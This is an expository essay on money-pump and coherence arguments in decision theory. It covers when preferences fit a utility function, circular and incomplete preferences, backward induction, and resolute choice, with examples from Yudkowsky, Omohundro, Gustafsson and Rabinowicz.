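# When the pursuit of goals is wasteful: money pumps, utility functions and the criteria for efficient steering

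## What it means to pursue a goal wastefully

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a machine, should choose given what it wants and believes. Much of the field uses the idea that a sensible agent acts as if it had assigned a number to every possible outcome and were trying to reach the highest number available. Economists call this assignment a utility function. It isn't obvious why an agent should act this way, but one old argument is that an agent whose choices fit no utility function will sooner or later be wasteful, either by paying for something it could have had for free or by turning down a gain it could have had without giving anything up.

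Arguments of this kind are called coherence arguments. They are attractive because they seem to assume only that an agent dislikes throwing away things it wants, whatever those things are. If that dislike alone were enough to require the agent to have a utility function, one could predict a good deal about how any competent agent behaves without knowing its goals. Whether it is enough depends on what counts as waste, and on what else must be true of the agent and the offers it receives.

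### The criterion and its vocabulary

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a rough version of the criterion in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They call an agent inefficient when it pays money and gets nothing in return, or when it turns down free money. Money here stands for any resource, or for any quantifiable difference in how much you care about one result over another, so an hour of driving or a tank of petrol counts. Their example is Aesop's fox, who tires himself out jumping for grapes and later refuses to pay a pittance for them. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Steve Omohundro (2009) described a narrower notion, exploitation, which means losing resources with no compensating benefit according to one's own values. Under both definitions, waste depends on the agent's own values, so a collector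 who pays a thousand pounds for a stamp has not wasted the money merely because nobody else would want it.

Here, an *outcome* is a full description of how things end up, in every respect the agent cares about. Johan Gustafsson uses "final outcome" in this sense in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). The description has to be full because otherwise an observer will see waste where there is none. Someone who drives around all afternoon and comes home has wasted petrol if she cares only about where she is. If she likes driving, "home after a pleasant drive" and "home" are different outcomes, and she used the petrol to get the one she prefers.

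A *preference* is a ranking of one option above another. It is *revealed* if an observer infers it from choices, and *stated* if the agent reports it or somebody assumes it. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, allowed for both. An economist might take a man's willingness to work longer for one thing than for another as conclusive evidence that he prefers it, while a psychologist might accept his remark that he prefers one coloured card to another. They also saw a problem with identifying preferences with single choices. Choices happen at different times, and each could reflect a momentary ranking that is consistent in itself, in which case no series of choices could establish how a man ranks three things. They therefore treated a preference as a disposition that lasts for a while, and choices as evidence for it. If the man changed his mind halfway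 through, his choices no longer show that his preferences were inconsistent.

A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. Preferences or behaviour are *representable* if some utility function of a stated kind fits them. The function must not be constant, because every choice maximizes a function that gives all outcomes the same number. Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) describes a trader who will give 4 strawberries for a plum but not 40 strawberries for an orange and an apple. These choices fit someone who values an orange at 2 apples, a plum at half an apple and a strawberry at a tenth of an apple. The trader need not have these numbers in mind, and the unit is arbitrary, since doubling all the numbers would not change the trades.

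A *strategy* is a plan for every choice the agent may face. One strategy *dominates* another if the agent would do better with it, by its own standards, whatever happens. Two of Yudkowsky's examples match the two halves of the definition of inefficiency. In the first, you trade an apple for 0.8 of an apple if a coin lands heads and 0.8 of an apple if it lands tails. Declining dominates accepting, so anyone who accepts loses 0.2 of an apple for nothing. In the second, you trade an apple for 1.1 apples whether a coin lands heads, lands tails or does anything else. Accepting now dominates declining, so anyone who declines passes up a free gain. Someone who stakes an apple on a coin flip to win three, and loses, was unlucky rather than inefficient, because the coin could have landed the other way and so neither staking the apple nor keeping it dominates the other.

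The agent must also have been able to find and take the better alternative. Yudkowsky notes that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation in complicated problems, and he and Soares grant that no finite mind is perfectly efficient. Searching for an hour to save one penny is usually wasteful too.

The criterion of waste does not determine what an agent should want. If someone prefers one topping in each pair drawn from three pizza toppings, there are eight possible sets of preferences. Six rank the toppings in order, and two are circular. The criterion could at most count against the two circular sets, and it gives no reason to choose one order over another. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point with two generals on opposite sides of a war, who may be equally skilled and want opposite things. Davidson and his colleagues compared their project to logic, which sets conditions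 on rational belief without supplying the beliefs. They agreed with Kant that one can state some conditions of rational valuing in purely formal terms, but unlike him, they did not think that any particular values follow from those conditions.

### Alice's fruit

In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades all 8 apples for 2 oranges, which leaves her with 3 oranges. She then trades 1 orange for 2 apples and another orange for 3 apples, so she ends with 5 apples and 1 orange.

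Suppose that an orange is worth $v$ apples to her. The first trade makes sense only if 2 oranges are worth at least 8 apples, so $v$ must be at least 4. The second makes sense only if $v$ is at most 2, and the third only if $v$ is at most 3. No value of $v$ satisfies all of these. What Alice gained or lost on each trade, measured in apples, depends on $v$, but the total does not:

| Value of an orange | 8 apples for 2 oranges | 1 orange for 2 apples | 1 orange for 3 apples | Total |
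|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 apple | −6 | +1 | +2 | −3 |
| 2.5 apples | −3 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −3 |
| 4 apples | 0 | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| 5 apples | +2 | −3 | −2 | −3 |

In symbols, $(2v - 8) + (2 - v) + (3 - v) = -3$, and $v$ cancels. Alice could have declined every offer and kept 8 apples and 1 orange, so an onlooker can tell that she made a mistake without knowing what oranges are worth to her. The onlooker would need to know that value to tell which trade was the mistake.

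One might object that the value of an orange need not stay fixed. With three oranges and no apples in the bowl, Alice may well want an apple more than she did at the start. But this does not rescue her. Let $u(a, o)$ be any utility function at all over holdings of apples and oranges, with whatever changes of relative value one likes. If each trade was acceptable to her, then

$$u(8,1) \le u(0,3) \le u(2,2) \le u(5,1),$$

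so 5 apples and an orange must rank at least as high as 8 apples and an orange. That is impossible if she always prefers more apples to fewer.

Calling Alice's trades wasteful means combining the preferences they reveal with one that somebody has to state or assume, namely that more fruit is better. That assumption is very modest in this case, but her trades alone do not establish it. Somebody who saw only the trades, and assumed nothing about fruit, could explain them with a utility function that ranks 5 apples and 1 orange above every other holding, or could suppose that Alice loves bartering.

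### Waste, exposure and representability

Alice's story makes it easy to run together several claims that can come apart.

*Actual waste* is a loss or forgone gain in the choices an agent actually faces, like the three apples she lost. *Exposure to waste* is a weaker condition. An agent is exposed if some possible series of offers would leave it with a dominated result, whether or not anybody ever makes those offers. *Non-representability* means that no utility function of the relevant kind fits the agent, and it is defined without reference to loss.

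An agent can be exposed to waste all its life and lose nothing if it never meets offers that exploit its weakness. *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (Omohundro, 2007) describes a male bird that saw its reflection in the bumper of Omohundro's family car, took it for a rival and flew at it for hours. It came back every day for a month. The bird must already have had this weakness, but in a world without bumpers it would have done the bird no harm. Omohundro concluded that evolution corrects such weaknesses only in the situations that actually occur.

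Anyone can lose to a trader who knows something they don't, so Gustafsson requires that the agent know in advance what decision problem it faces, including all the offers to come. If the agent still pays for something it could have kept for free, the cause is much more likely to be its preferences than its ignorance.

The link between waste and representability is looser than Alice's full story suggests. Suppose that she stops after the second trade, with 2 apples and 2 oranges. No fixed price for an orange explains both trades, since the first makes sense only if an orange is worth at least 4 apples and the second only if it is worth at most 2. Yet she could otherwise have had only 8 apples and 1 orange, 3 oranges and no apples, or (by making only the second trade) 10 apples and no oranges. Each of these has less of one fruit than she ended up with, so none dominates her result. A utility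 function can also fit her choices, for instance one on which the first two apples matter a great deal and the next six hardly at all. Yudkowsky claims that if no consistent set of relative values explains Alice's trades, there must be some way to rearrange them and get strictly more fruit. This is false if the offers are all or nothing, but true if she can make trades in part. Half of the first trade, 4 apples for 1 orange, would have left her with 4 apples and 2 oranges, two more apples than she got.

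Having a utility function does not fully protect you from waste either. Gustafsson discusses an endless series of offers, each of which adds to your money. You may stop at any point and keep what you have, but if you accept every offer, you must give it all back and pay something extra. Wherever you stop, one more trade would have left you richer, so anyone who likes money has to forgo a sure gain, however orderly their preferences. Gustafsson argues that only being exploitable should count as a sign of irrationality, and that forgoing a sure benefit should not. This keeps exploitability in the definition of inefficiency but drops forgone sure gains, at least for infinite cases.

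Actual waste implies exposure, because an offer that somebody made is a possible one. The reverse does not hold, since an exposed agent may never receive such an offer. It is disputed whether an agent that fits no utility function must be wasteful in either sense. Yudkowsky and Soares, summarizing a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s, write that an entity pursuing some outcomes over others must be inefficient or else fit a utility function and a set of probabilities. By their own definition, "inefficient" describes something the agent did. Omohundro, drawing on the same body of theory, concludes only that the agent is vulnerable to exploitation. Yudkowsky used the stronger wording in 2017, writing that if you do not fit, you "must be visibly shooting yourself in the foot", though he admitted in a footnote that his examples were not proofs but "more like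 intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist".

### Where the arguments came from

The oldest versions are about betting. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, in an essay published in 1931, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, whose main statement is *La prévision* (1937), argued that anyone whose degrees of belief violate the laws of probability is open to a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens, which philosophers call a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of someone who is 51 per cent confident that a statement is true and also 51 per cent confident that it is false. That person will pay 51 cents for each of two bets that together pay exactly one dollar, and so will lose two cents either way. The usual conclusion is that such a person is open to the loss, but the encyclopedia notes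 that some versions add the premise that the person will actually take the bets, to bring the inconsistency closer to a real loss.

Davidson and colleagues extended the idea from beliefs to preferences in 1955, using a story they credited to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. Mr. S. prefers the first of three academic jobs to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. A department head charges him a fee for each move to the job he likes better. Such a series of trades has been called a "money pump" since 1965.

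Omohundro applied the argument to artificial agents in his talks of 2007 and 2008 and in a paper, *The basic AI drives* (2008). The classical theorists had started from axioms that a rational person was supposed to accept. Omohundro thought it hard to argue that a machine with a complicated history would satisfy any such axioms. He thought it much easier to argue that the machine would waste resources by violating them, and that if it could modify itself, it would have a reason to stop. He measured the waste in space, time, matter and free energy (energy in a form that can do useful work). His first example was a traveller who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley, and who therefore never stops driving.

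## Preferences that run in a circle

Omohundro's traveller is the simplest kind of agent that no utility function fits. Each of his three cities ranks below one of the others, so whichever city got the highest number, he would prefer a city with a lower one. Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* gives the same pattern with pizza. A diner prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. A waiter is about to serve her a slice of mushroom pizza when he offers to change it to pineapple for one cent, and she pays. Before the pineapple slice arrives, he offers to change it to onion for free, and then from onion to mushroom, also for free. She accepts both offers and ends up with the mushroom slice she started with and one cent less.

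Sensible-looking rules can produce such circles. Suppose the diner judges pizzas on taste, price and healthiness, and prefers whichever of two pizzas wins on at least two counts. From best to worst, her order is onion, pineapple, mushroom on taste; pineapple, mushroom, onion on price; and mushroom, onion, pineapple on healthiness. Comparing them two at a time, she gets Yudkowsky's circle. *Money-Pump Arguments* mentions an example of this form from 1954, and another about coffee. You have a sweet tooth, but you prefer less sugar when you can't taste the difference. You can't tell one lump from two, or two from three, but you can tell one from three. So you prefer one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

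### What it takes to lose the cent

To lose her cent, the diner must have circular preferences, care about money, and be willing to pay for a change of pizza. Gustafsson therefore assumes that anyone who prefers one thing to another would still prefer it if it were slightly worse, perhaps because it cost a thousandth of a cent. He calls the worse version a souring. For someone who cares only about things that come in whole units, he replaces the certain loss of a tiny amount with a small chance of losing one unit.

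The money pump works only if her preferences stay the same through all three swaps and she regards the last slice as the same outcome as the first. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *A confusion about preference orderings* points out that her past trades must not influence whether she wants to make the next one. If she treats "mushroom after three swaps" as a different outcome from "mushroom", the circle may disappear. Whether she may make that distinction depends on what utility functions rank.

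Finally, she treats each offer as if it were the only choice she would make, which decision theorists call myopic choice. A reader of Gustafsson's book objected to this assumption on the same forum, in *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, because an agent could look at the whole series of offers before starting.

In a 2013 article, Gustafsson tried to do without the series of trades by imagining all three options offered at once, so that whatever the person takes, she prefers another option. Adrian Piper replied in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic* (2014) that if choices reveal preferences, a single choice reveals only that the person most wanted what she took. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic*, argued that the old objections to the series have counterparts for the single choice. Piper's reply has less force against someone who states her circular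 preferences beforehand, but even then it's hard to find any waste, because the diner would rather have had another slice whichever one she took. In the series, by contrast, she pays a cent to end up with her own mushroom slice, which she could have avoided. Mushroom with the cent beats mushroom without it, and also beats everything that mushroom without it beats.

### When a utility function fits

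For a finite set of outcomes, a short theorem settles which preferences fit a utility function. Write $X \succsim Y$ if the agent likes $X$ at least as much as $Y$, and $X \succ Y$ if $X \succsim Y$ but not $Y \succsim X$. Preferences are *complete* if, for every $X$ and $Y$, either $X \succsim Y$ or $Y \succsim X$. They are *transitive* if $X \succsim Y$ and $Y \succsim Z$ together imply $X \succsim Z$. On a finite set, there is a function $u$ with

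$$X \succsim Y \quad\text{if and only if}\quad u(X) \ge u(Y)$$

exactly when the preferences are both complete and transitive.

If a utility function represents the preferences, they are complete and transitive because the relation "at least as great as" between numbers is. For the other direction, let $u(X)$ be the number of outcomes that the agent likes no more than $X$, including $X$ itself. If $X \succsim Y$, then by transitivity everything that counts towards $Y$'s number also counts towards $X$'s, so $u(X) \ge u(Y)$. If $X \succsim Y$ is false, completeness gives $Y \succ X$. Everything that counts towards $X$'s number then counts towards $Y$'s, and so does $Y$ itself, which doesn't count towards $X$'s. So $u(Y) > u(X)$. The function is constant only if the agent is indifferent between all the outcomes. The construction fails for the diner because each pizza's number includes only that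 pizza and the one it beats, so all three get the number 2 even though the diner isn't indifferent between them.

Suppose preferred outcomes must get higher numbers, but outcomes between which the agent is indifferent may get different numbers. A finite set of outcomes can be numbered this way as long as it contains no circles of strict preference. There is then always an outcome to which the agent prefers no other, so one can give it the highest number, set it aside, and repeat with the rest.

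The difference between the two versions matters for someone who cares only about how her coffee tastes. She is indifferent between one lump of sugar and two, and between two and three, but prefers three to one. Although her strict preferences don't form a circle, no function can assign equal values within each of the first two pairs and unequal values within the third. Gustafsson shows how small payments turn these preferences into a circle. Suppose she prefers three lumps at a cent to one free lump. Since she can't taste the difference between two lumps and three, she prefers two lumps at half a cent to three at a cent. For the same reason, she prefers one free lump to two at half a cent. At those prices, she prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

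This assumes that a small cost always breaks a tie, but someone torn between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston may still be torn when Boston costs a dollar. Her indifference then behaves like a gap in her preferences, which needs a different kind of pump. Gustafsson also has a derivation that doesn't use money to break ties. Suppose that $A \succ B$, $B \succsim C$ and $C \succsim A$, and that exactly one of three events will happen. One lottery pays $A$, $B$ or $C$ depending on the event, a second pays $B$, $C$ or $A$, and a third pays $C$, $A$ or $B$. Compare the first lottery with the second, the second with the third, and the third with the first. Each time, the former pays something at least as good in every event and something better in one. If that is enough to make a lottery preferable, the three lotteries form a circle of strict preference. So for an agent with complete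 preferences over finitely many outcomes, any failure to fit a utility function leads to a circle, given one of these extra premises.

Complete and transitive preferences over an infinite set of outcomes may have no utility function. Suppose that a buyer of gold bars cares first about purity and considers weight only to break exact ties, and that purity and weight can each be any number from 0 to 1. Such preferences are called lexicographic, because dictionaries order words this way. They are complete and transitive. But for each purity, a utility function would have to give the heaviest bar a higher number than the lightest, which leaves an interval between the two numbers. Intervals for different purities cannot overlap, because the buyer prefers any purer bar to any less pure one. Each interval contains a fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as there are numbers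 from 0 to 1, but there are fewer. A utility function exists only if there is also a list of outcomes, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, such that whenever $X \succ Y$, some $Z$ on the list satisfies $X \succsim Z \succsim Y$.

No utility function represents the gold buyer's preferences, but a cyclic money pump doesn't work on her. She never accepts a trade that moves her down her ranking, so no finite series of trades she accepts can leave her with less gold of the same purity.

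### Seeing the trades coming

Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that even a diner with circular preferences needn't waste her cent if she can see what is coming. Suppose she knows all three offers in advance and uses backward induction, which means settling the last choice first. If she had the onion slice, she would swap it for mushroom, so accepting onion means ending up with mushroom, a cent down. She prefers pineapple to mushroom, so once she had paid the cent, she would keep the pineapple. Paying therefore gets her pineapple, which she prefers to having mushroom and keeping the cent. She pays, eats the pineapple and has wasted nothing, although her preferences still run in a circle.

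She has to foresee her own later choices as well as the waiter's offers. Decision theorists call a planner naive if she picks a plan for its result without asking whether she will stick to it. A diner with circular preferences has no best result to aim for, but she might reasonably rule out only those results that some other result beats across the board, as free mushroom beats mushroom for a cent. This doesn't rule out onion for a cent, so a naive diner may set out to get onion and then take mushroom when the waiter offers it.

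Wlodek Rabinowicz's *Money pump with foresight* (2000) presents a series of trades that foresight does not prevent. Suppose you prefer $A$ to $B$, $B$ to $C$ and $C$ to $A$, and let $A^-$ be a slightly worse version of $A$ that you still prefer to $B$. You start with $A$. The trader will make exactly three offers. He offers $C$ if you have $A$, $B$ if you have $C$, and $A^-$ if you have $B$. If you decline, he makes the same offer again. The table shows what you end up with if you use backward induction.

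| Offers left | If you have $A$ | If you have $C$ | If you have $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $C$ | $B$ | $A^-$ |
| 2 | $B$ | $A^-$ | |
| 3 | $A^-$ | | |

With one offer left, you accept whatever the trader offers. With two left and $A$ in your hands, accepting leads to $C$ and then $B$, while declining leads to $C$, so you accept. With two left and $C$ in your hands, accepting leads to $A^-$ and declining to $B$, so you accept again. At the start, accepting therefore leads to $A^-$ and declining to $B$, so you accept and end up with $A^-$, although you could have kept $A$ by refusing all three offers. In the waiter's simpler series, a single refusal ended the offers, but the trader continues making offers after you refuse.

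A well-known worry about this reasoning is that it assumes you would go on choosing sensibly after doing something foolish. If backward induction is right, you will never decline the first offer, yet you have to work out what would happen if you did. Rabinowicz thought that his series was too short for this to matter, because you could have evidence of a past mistake only at the last offer. Tom Dougherty (2014), in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, pointed out that this was wrong, because if you decline the first offer, you already have such evidence at the second, with another choice still to predict.

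Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoided this worry by having the trader ask for money first. You start with $A$ again. The trader first offers $A^-$, which means you keep $A$ but pay him a small amount to go away. If you refuse, he offers $B$. If you refuse that too, he offers $C$, and if you refuse $C$, you keep $A$. Accepting any offer ends the series. At the last offer you would take $C$, since you prefer it to $A$. Refusing $B$ would therefore get you $C$, so you would take $B$. Refusing $A^-$ would therefore get you $B$, so you take $A^-$. In the restaurant, the diner pays the waiter a cent to leave her alone with the mushroom slice she already has, because she knows she would otherwise end up with onion.

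At every point in this series, the recommended move ends it, so the argument needs to assume only that you stay rational, and expect to stay rational, as long as you have made no mistakes. Suppose that refusing $A^-$ were rational. You would then reach the offer of $B$ without having made a mistake. If refusing $B$ were rational too, you could count on taking $C$ at the end, so you would be giving up $B$ for $C$, which you like less. Refusing $B$ would therefore be irrational, and you would take $B$. But then refusing $A^-$ gets you $B$, which you like less than $A^-$, so that refusal would be irrational too. The argument works for circles of any length if the trader asks for the payment first and then offers the remaining options in order.

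An earlier series of offers from Rabinowicz shows the other kind of inefficiency, in which an agent passes up a free gain. You have $A$, and the trader offers $B$ for it, then $C$ for $B$, then $A^+$ for $C$, where $A^+$ is $A$ plus some money, which you still like less than $C$. Any refusal ends the series. You would refuse the last offer and keep $C$. Trading $B$ for $C$ would therefore leave you with $C$, and you prefer $B$, so you would refuse the second offer too. Trading $A$ for $B$ would then leave you with $B$, and you prefer $A$, so you refuse the first offer. You keep $A$, although accepting all three offers would have given you $A$ and the extra money.

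Dougherty's own pump doesn't rely on backward induction. Jones prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry and vanilla to chocolate, and she has a pint of each. An ice-cream man offers her strawberry for vanilla and a little money, then chocolate for strawberry, then vanilla for chocolate. Each trade gives her a flavour she prefers to the one she gives up, whatever she does about the other two offers. If she accepts all three, she still has a pint of each but less money. Dougherty admits that this works only if her preferences between flavours don't depend on how much of each she has, and only if accepting one offer doesn't cause her to accept the others. If it does, she should compare accepting all three with refusing all three. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz doubt that one can rule out such influence, because a choice can affect how rationally she chooses later.

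### Keeping to a plan

In the series that starts with a payment, the diner knows that she could keep her slice for free by refusing three times. She pays because she expects to take pineapple at the last offer. This prediction relies on what Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, the premise that whether it is rational to choose an option depends only on what you can still reach. Earlier plans and lost opportunities don't matter, even if the diner remembers them, except where they change an outcome she cares about.

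The unsigned web page *On Money-Pump Arguments* rejects separability outright. Its writer believes that in some decision problems an agent does well only if it chooses as part of a policy that also covers situations that did not come about. If so, separability isn't a universal law. But the waiter's series doesn't reward the diner for what she would have done in other situations, so the page gives her no particular reason to abandon separability here.

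Separability also makes it slightly harder to call the diner wasteful. If she is certain to take pineapple at the end, then when the waiter asks for his cent, she cannot get the free mushroom slice, and paying is the best she can do. Gustafsson accepts this and says that her first choice is rational given her preferences. He places the fault in the preferences, because their circular structure keeps the free slice out of her reach. The philosopher Johanna Thoma points out that backward induction means judging each choice by the options open at the time, while complaining about the whole series means judging it by the options open at the start. She argues that neither standard alone can justify both the backward induction and the complaint. Gustafsson sees no harm in holding people to both standards, because they never conflict for someone whose preferences fit expected utility theory, the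 standard account of choice under risk.

Resolute choice offers the diner a way out. Edward McClennen built it into a general theory of decisions over time in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute person makes a plan and keeps to it, even where she would choose differently if she had not made it. A diner with circular preferences who uses backward induction pays the waiter. A resolute diner with the same preferences decides at the start to refuse every offer, does so, and eats the same slice for free. If the objection to circular preferences is that they cost the diner money, it is hard to see how it applies to the resolute diner. She can even defend refusing pineapple at the last offer, because if she had been the sort of person who would accept it, she would have paid the cent at the start. David Gauthier defended keeping to plans on similar grounds.

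Gustafsson replies that this defence comes too late. When the waiter offers pineapple, the alternative to keeping her plan is no longer paying the cent but getting pineapple, which she prefers, all things considered. If the descriptions of the outcomes already include everything she cares about, keeping to the plan means acting against her own preference, which he thinks is irrational. If she keeps to the plan by changing her preferences to like mushroom best, she has given up the circle, and the argument against it has succeeded. If she makes herself unable to accept later offers, like Odysseus tied to the mast, she has taken an extra option that the original series didn't contain, and a trader could allow for that option by making it expensive. She might instead care about keeping to plans for its own sake, but then "mushroom, as planned" is a different outcome from "mushroom", so she has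 redescribed the circle.

Rabinowicz takes a more modest position. He grants that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser, but denies that rationality requires anyone to be resolute, because he thinks the rationality of actions is local rather than global. His view allows for people who use backward induction and pay, but it gives no reason to think that a resolute person with circular preferences wastes anything. Gustafsson's reply is about whether she chooses rationally, and even if he is right, she still has her cent. So whether circular preferences lead to waste depends on how the agent makes its later choices. The pump fails if the agent knew about the offers when it planned and keeps to a good plan.

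No single ranking of the slices fits all the resolute diner's choices. On a day when the waiter offers her only pineapple or mushroom, she takes pineapple, but at the end of the planned series she keeps mushroom when she could have pineapple. A function that ranks free mushroom first fits everything she does in this series, but to represent her choices on both occasions, a utility function must rank plans and histories as well as slices. Piper understands resolution differently, arguing in *McClennen on Resolute Choice* that to act resolutely is to act only on one's genuine preferences and so to keep them transitive. Anyone who is resolute in her sense no longer has circular preferences, and if her preferences over a finite set are also complete, the theorem guarantees that a utility function represents them. Piper adds that keeping preferences transitive is still not the same as maximizing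 utility in any substantial sense.

Arif Ahmed's policy of self-regulation is less demanding than resolution. You refuse any option that may lead to a result you would not have picked from all the available plans, as long as you can avoid such results. The diner would then refuse to pay the cent, take onion at the next offer and lose nothing. Gustafsson answers with a pump that uses a lottery. You hold a ticket with an equal chance of winning $A$, $B$ or $C$. For a small fee, the trader will leave you alone. Otherwise he will wait for the draw and then offer you, for twice the fee, the option you prefer to whatever you won. You would accept, so refusing to pay now gets you the same three chances at twice the price. You would not have picked either result at the start, when you could have had the ticket for free. Since you cannot avoid such a result, Ahmed's policy rules out neither option,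 and you pay the smaller fee.

### Whether anyone meets such offers

Few people have met a trader like this. The LessWrong thread *Real-world examples of money-pumping?* collects possible reasons: the conditions may be too specific for anyone to find, the gain on each trade may be too small to bother with, or people may simply tell the trader to go away. Alternatively, pumping may be common, but people lose time, attention or status to it instead of money. Gustafsson cites an experimental finding that people don't let themselves be pumped continuously. He thinks that if they avoid it by revising their preferences, they have learned the intended lesson of the argument.

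Gustafsson also has a more general answer. He holds that if certain preferences would force you to do something irrational in some possible situation, they are irrational in every situation, because whether you are rational shouldn't depend on which situation you happen to be in. It then doesn't matter how likely the offers are. But this premise only supports the conclusion that an agent exposed to waste is irrational, not that the agent will actually waste anything. Gustafsson says that his argument does not aim to show that circular preferences are likely to have bad effects. In their joint article, he and Rabinowicz leave open whether exposure to waste shows that anything is wrong with the agent at all.

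A better answer, when the concern is actual waste, is that a series of choices can waste money without a swindler. Dougherty notes that his ice-cream man could be a kindly old gentleman who wants everyone to have the flavour they like and charges a token fee. Omohundro's example doesn't even need a trader. His traveller spends money on taxis going round in a circle, and the drivers take him only where he asks to go.

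John Cantwell described a decision problem in 2002 that also applies to the diner. Suppose she can choose among three streets. On the first she can have mushroom pizza for a cent or onion for free, on the second onion for a cent or pineapple for free, and on the third pineapple for a cent or mushroom for free. On each street she prefers the pizza that costs a cent, even though it is free on another street. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz reject this case as an exploitation scheme, because she may end up with something she prefers to what she had before, and it isn't clear that anyone profits at her expense. But the criterion of waste doesn't require anyone to profit. She pays a cent for a pizza she could have had for free, even if she knows all the prices beforehand.

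Even with circular preferences, the diner wastes money only if the prices follow a certain pattern. If mushroom also cost a cent on the third street, she could pay for it on the first without wasting anything, because it wouldn't be free anywhere. Even at the original prices, she could avoid the loss by planning to have the free mushroom and then walking past the pineapple.

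## Preferences with gaps

An agent's preferences can fail to fit a utility function even if they aren't circular. Suppose someone wins a holiday and is torn between free trips to Austin and Boston. Adding a dollar to either trip doesn't settle the choice, so her preferences have a gap and aren't complete.

### Gaps and ties

There are two ways to prefer neither of two options. If the prizewinner is indifferent between $A$ and $B$, she likes each at least as much as the other. If she has a gap between them, written $A \parallel B$, she likes neither at least as much as the other. These definitions alone make no practical difference. Gustafsson points out in *Money-Pump Arguments* that if an agent fits expected utility theory, replacing all its ties with gaps would make it no easier to exploit. He therefore stipulates that a gap, unlike a tie, must survive at least some small worsening of one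 option. If you are indifferent between two ten-dollar notes, adding a cent to either makes you prefer it. In an example Gustafsson takes from Jean-Paul Sartre, you must choose between caring for your mother and fighting for your country, and an offer to pay your bus fare to the front would hardly make you prefer fighting.

In another of his examples, from Robert Aumann, you prefer cocoa to a lottery between coffee and tea if the lottery will probably give you coffee, and you prefer the lottery if it will probably give you tea. There may be a range of probabilities in which you prefer neither, rather than an exact probability at which you switch.

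The prizewinner has to choose a city, but one choice doesn't reveal whether she preferred that city, was indifferent or picked it despite a gap in her preferences. A pattern of choices can reveal more. Suppose that she sometimes picks Austin and sometimes Boston, that she still sometimes picks Boston when Austin comes with a dollar, and that she always takes Austin with a dollar over Austin without one. Indifference between the cities would not produce this pattern.

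Let $A$ and $B$ be the free trips to Austin and Boston, and let a plus or minus sign mean that she is a dollar richer or poorer. Like the coffee drinker who can't taste one extra lump, she fits no utility function of the kind in the theorem. She has no preference between $A$ and $B$ or between $A^+$ and $B$, so the function would have to assign all three the same number, but she prefers $A^+$ to $A$.

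If a function may give different numbers to outcomes she doesn't rank, many functions fit, but each ranks Austin and Boston in a way she doesn't. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth objects that using such a function treats the missing preference as one the observer hasn't discovered yet. A set of functions avoids this. The set fits her if she prefers one option to another exactly when every function in the set gives it a higher number. For example, let $u_1$ give $B$, $A$ and $A^+$ the numbers 0, 1 and 2, and let $u_2$ give them 3, 1 and 2. Both functions put $A^+$ above $A$, but $u_1$ puts $B$ below both options and $u_2$ puts it above both.

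This works for any finite set of outcomes if her preferences are transitive and she has no exact ties. If $X$ and $Y$ are unranked, adding a preference for $X$ over $Y$ can't create a circle, because a circle would need a chain of preferences leading from $Y$ down to $X$, and by transitivity she would then already prefer $Y$. So some function fits her preferences and puts $X$ above $Y$, and another fits them and puts $Y$ above $X$. The functions for all the unranked pairs agree on all her preferences, and for each unranked pair at least two of them disagree. Mathematicians call the smallest number of functions needed for this the order dimension of the ranking.

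Similar results hold for choice under uncertainty. Nau, in *The shape of incomplete preferences* (2006), dropped completeness from a standard set of axioms and showed that a convex set of expected utilities represents preferences that satisfy the remaining axioms. A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. In general, the utility a member assigns to an outcome may depend on the state of the world in which the outcome occurs.

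### Swaps that nobody has to make

Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for gaps in 1997. The prizewinner holds the ticket to Austin. A trader offers to swap it for the ticket to Boston, and if she accepts, he offers to swap back for a one-dollar fee. She knows about both offers in advance. She may accept the first because she doesn't prefer Austin to Boston, and the second because she doesn't prefer Boston to Austin minus a dollar. If she accepts both, she has paid a dollar to end up with the ticket she started with.

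She may also refuse either swap, and then she loses nothing. By contrast, in the series that began with a payment, backward induction required the diner with circular preferences to pay. Gustafsson calls pumps like the diner's forcing and pumps like Chang's non-forcing. He adds that a non-forcing pump is a poor way to make money, because the trader may only end up swapping a trip to Boston for a trip to Austin.

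So whether she wastes anything depends on how she picks when she has no preference. If she tosses a coin at each offer, she pays the dollar one time in four. If the trader keeps coming back, over forty offers she accepts about twenty swaps and pays about ten dollars. If she always keeps what she has, she pays nothing.

### Gustafsson's argument for completeness

Gustafsson asks which choice was the mistake when she accepts both swaps. He holds that a series of choices can be irrational only if at least one of the choices is, or if the agent's preferences or beliefs were irrational all along. The second swap can't be the mistake, because the free trip to Austin is gone by then and she is choosing between two options she hasn't ranked. This relies on the premise of separability, which says that only the options she can still reach matter. So the mistake must be the first swap. Gustafsson also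 holds that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what she will do later, so the first swap is a mistake even if she then keeps Boston. He thinks that, as a precaution, she should never give up a trip for a choice between a worse version of it and another option, unless she prefers that other option to the worse version.

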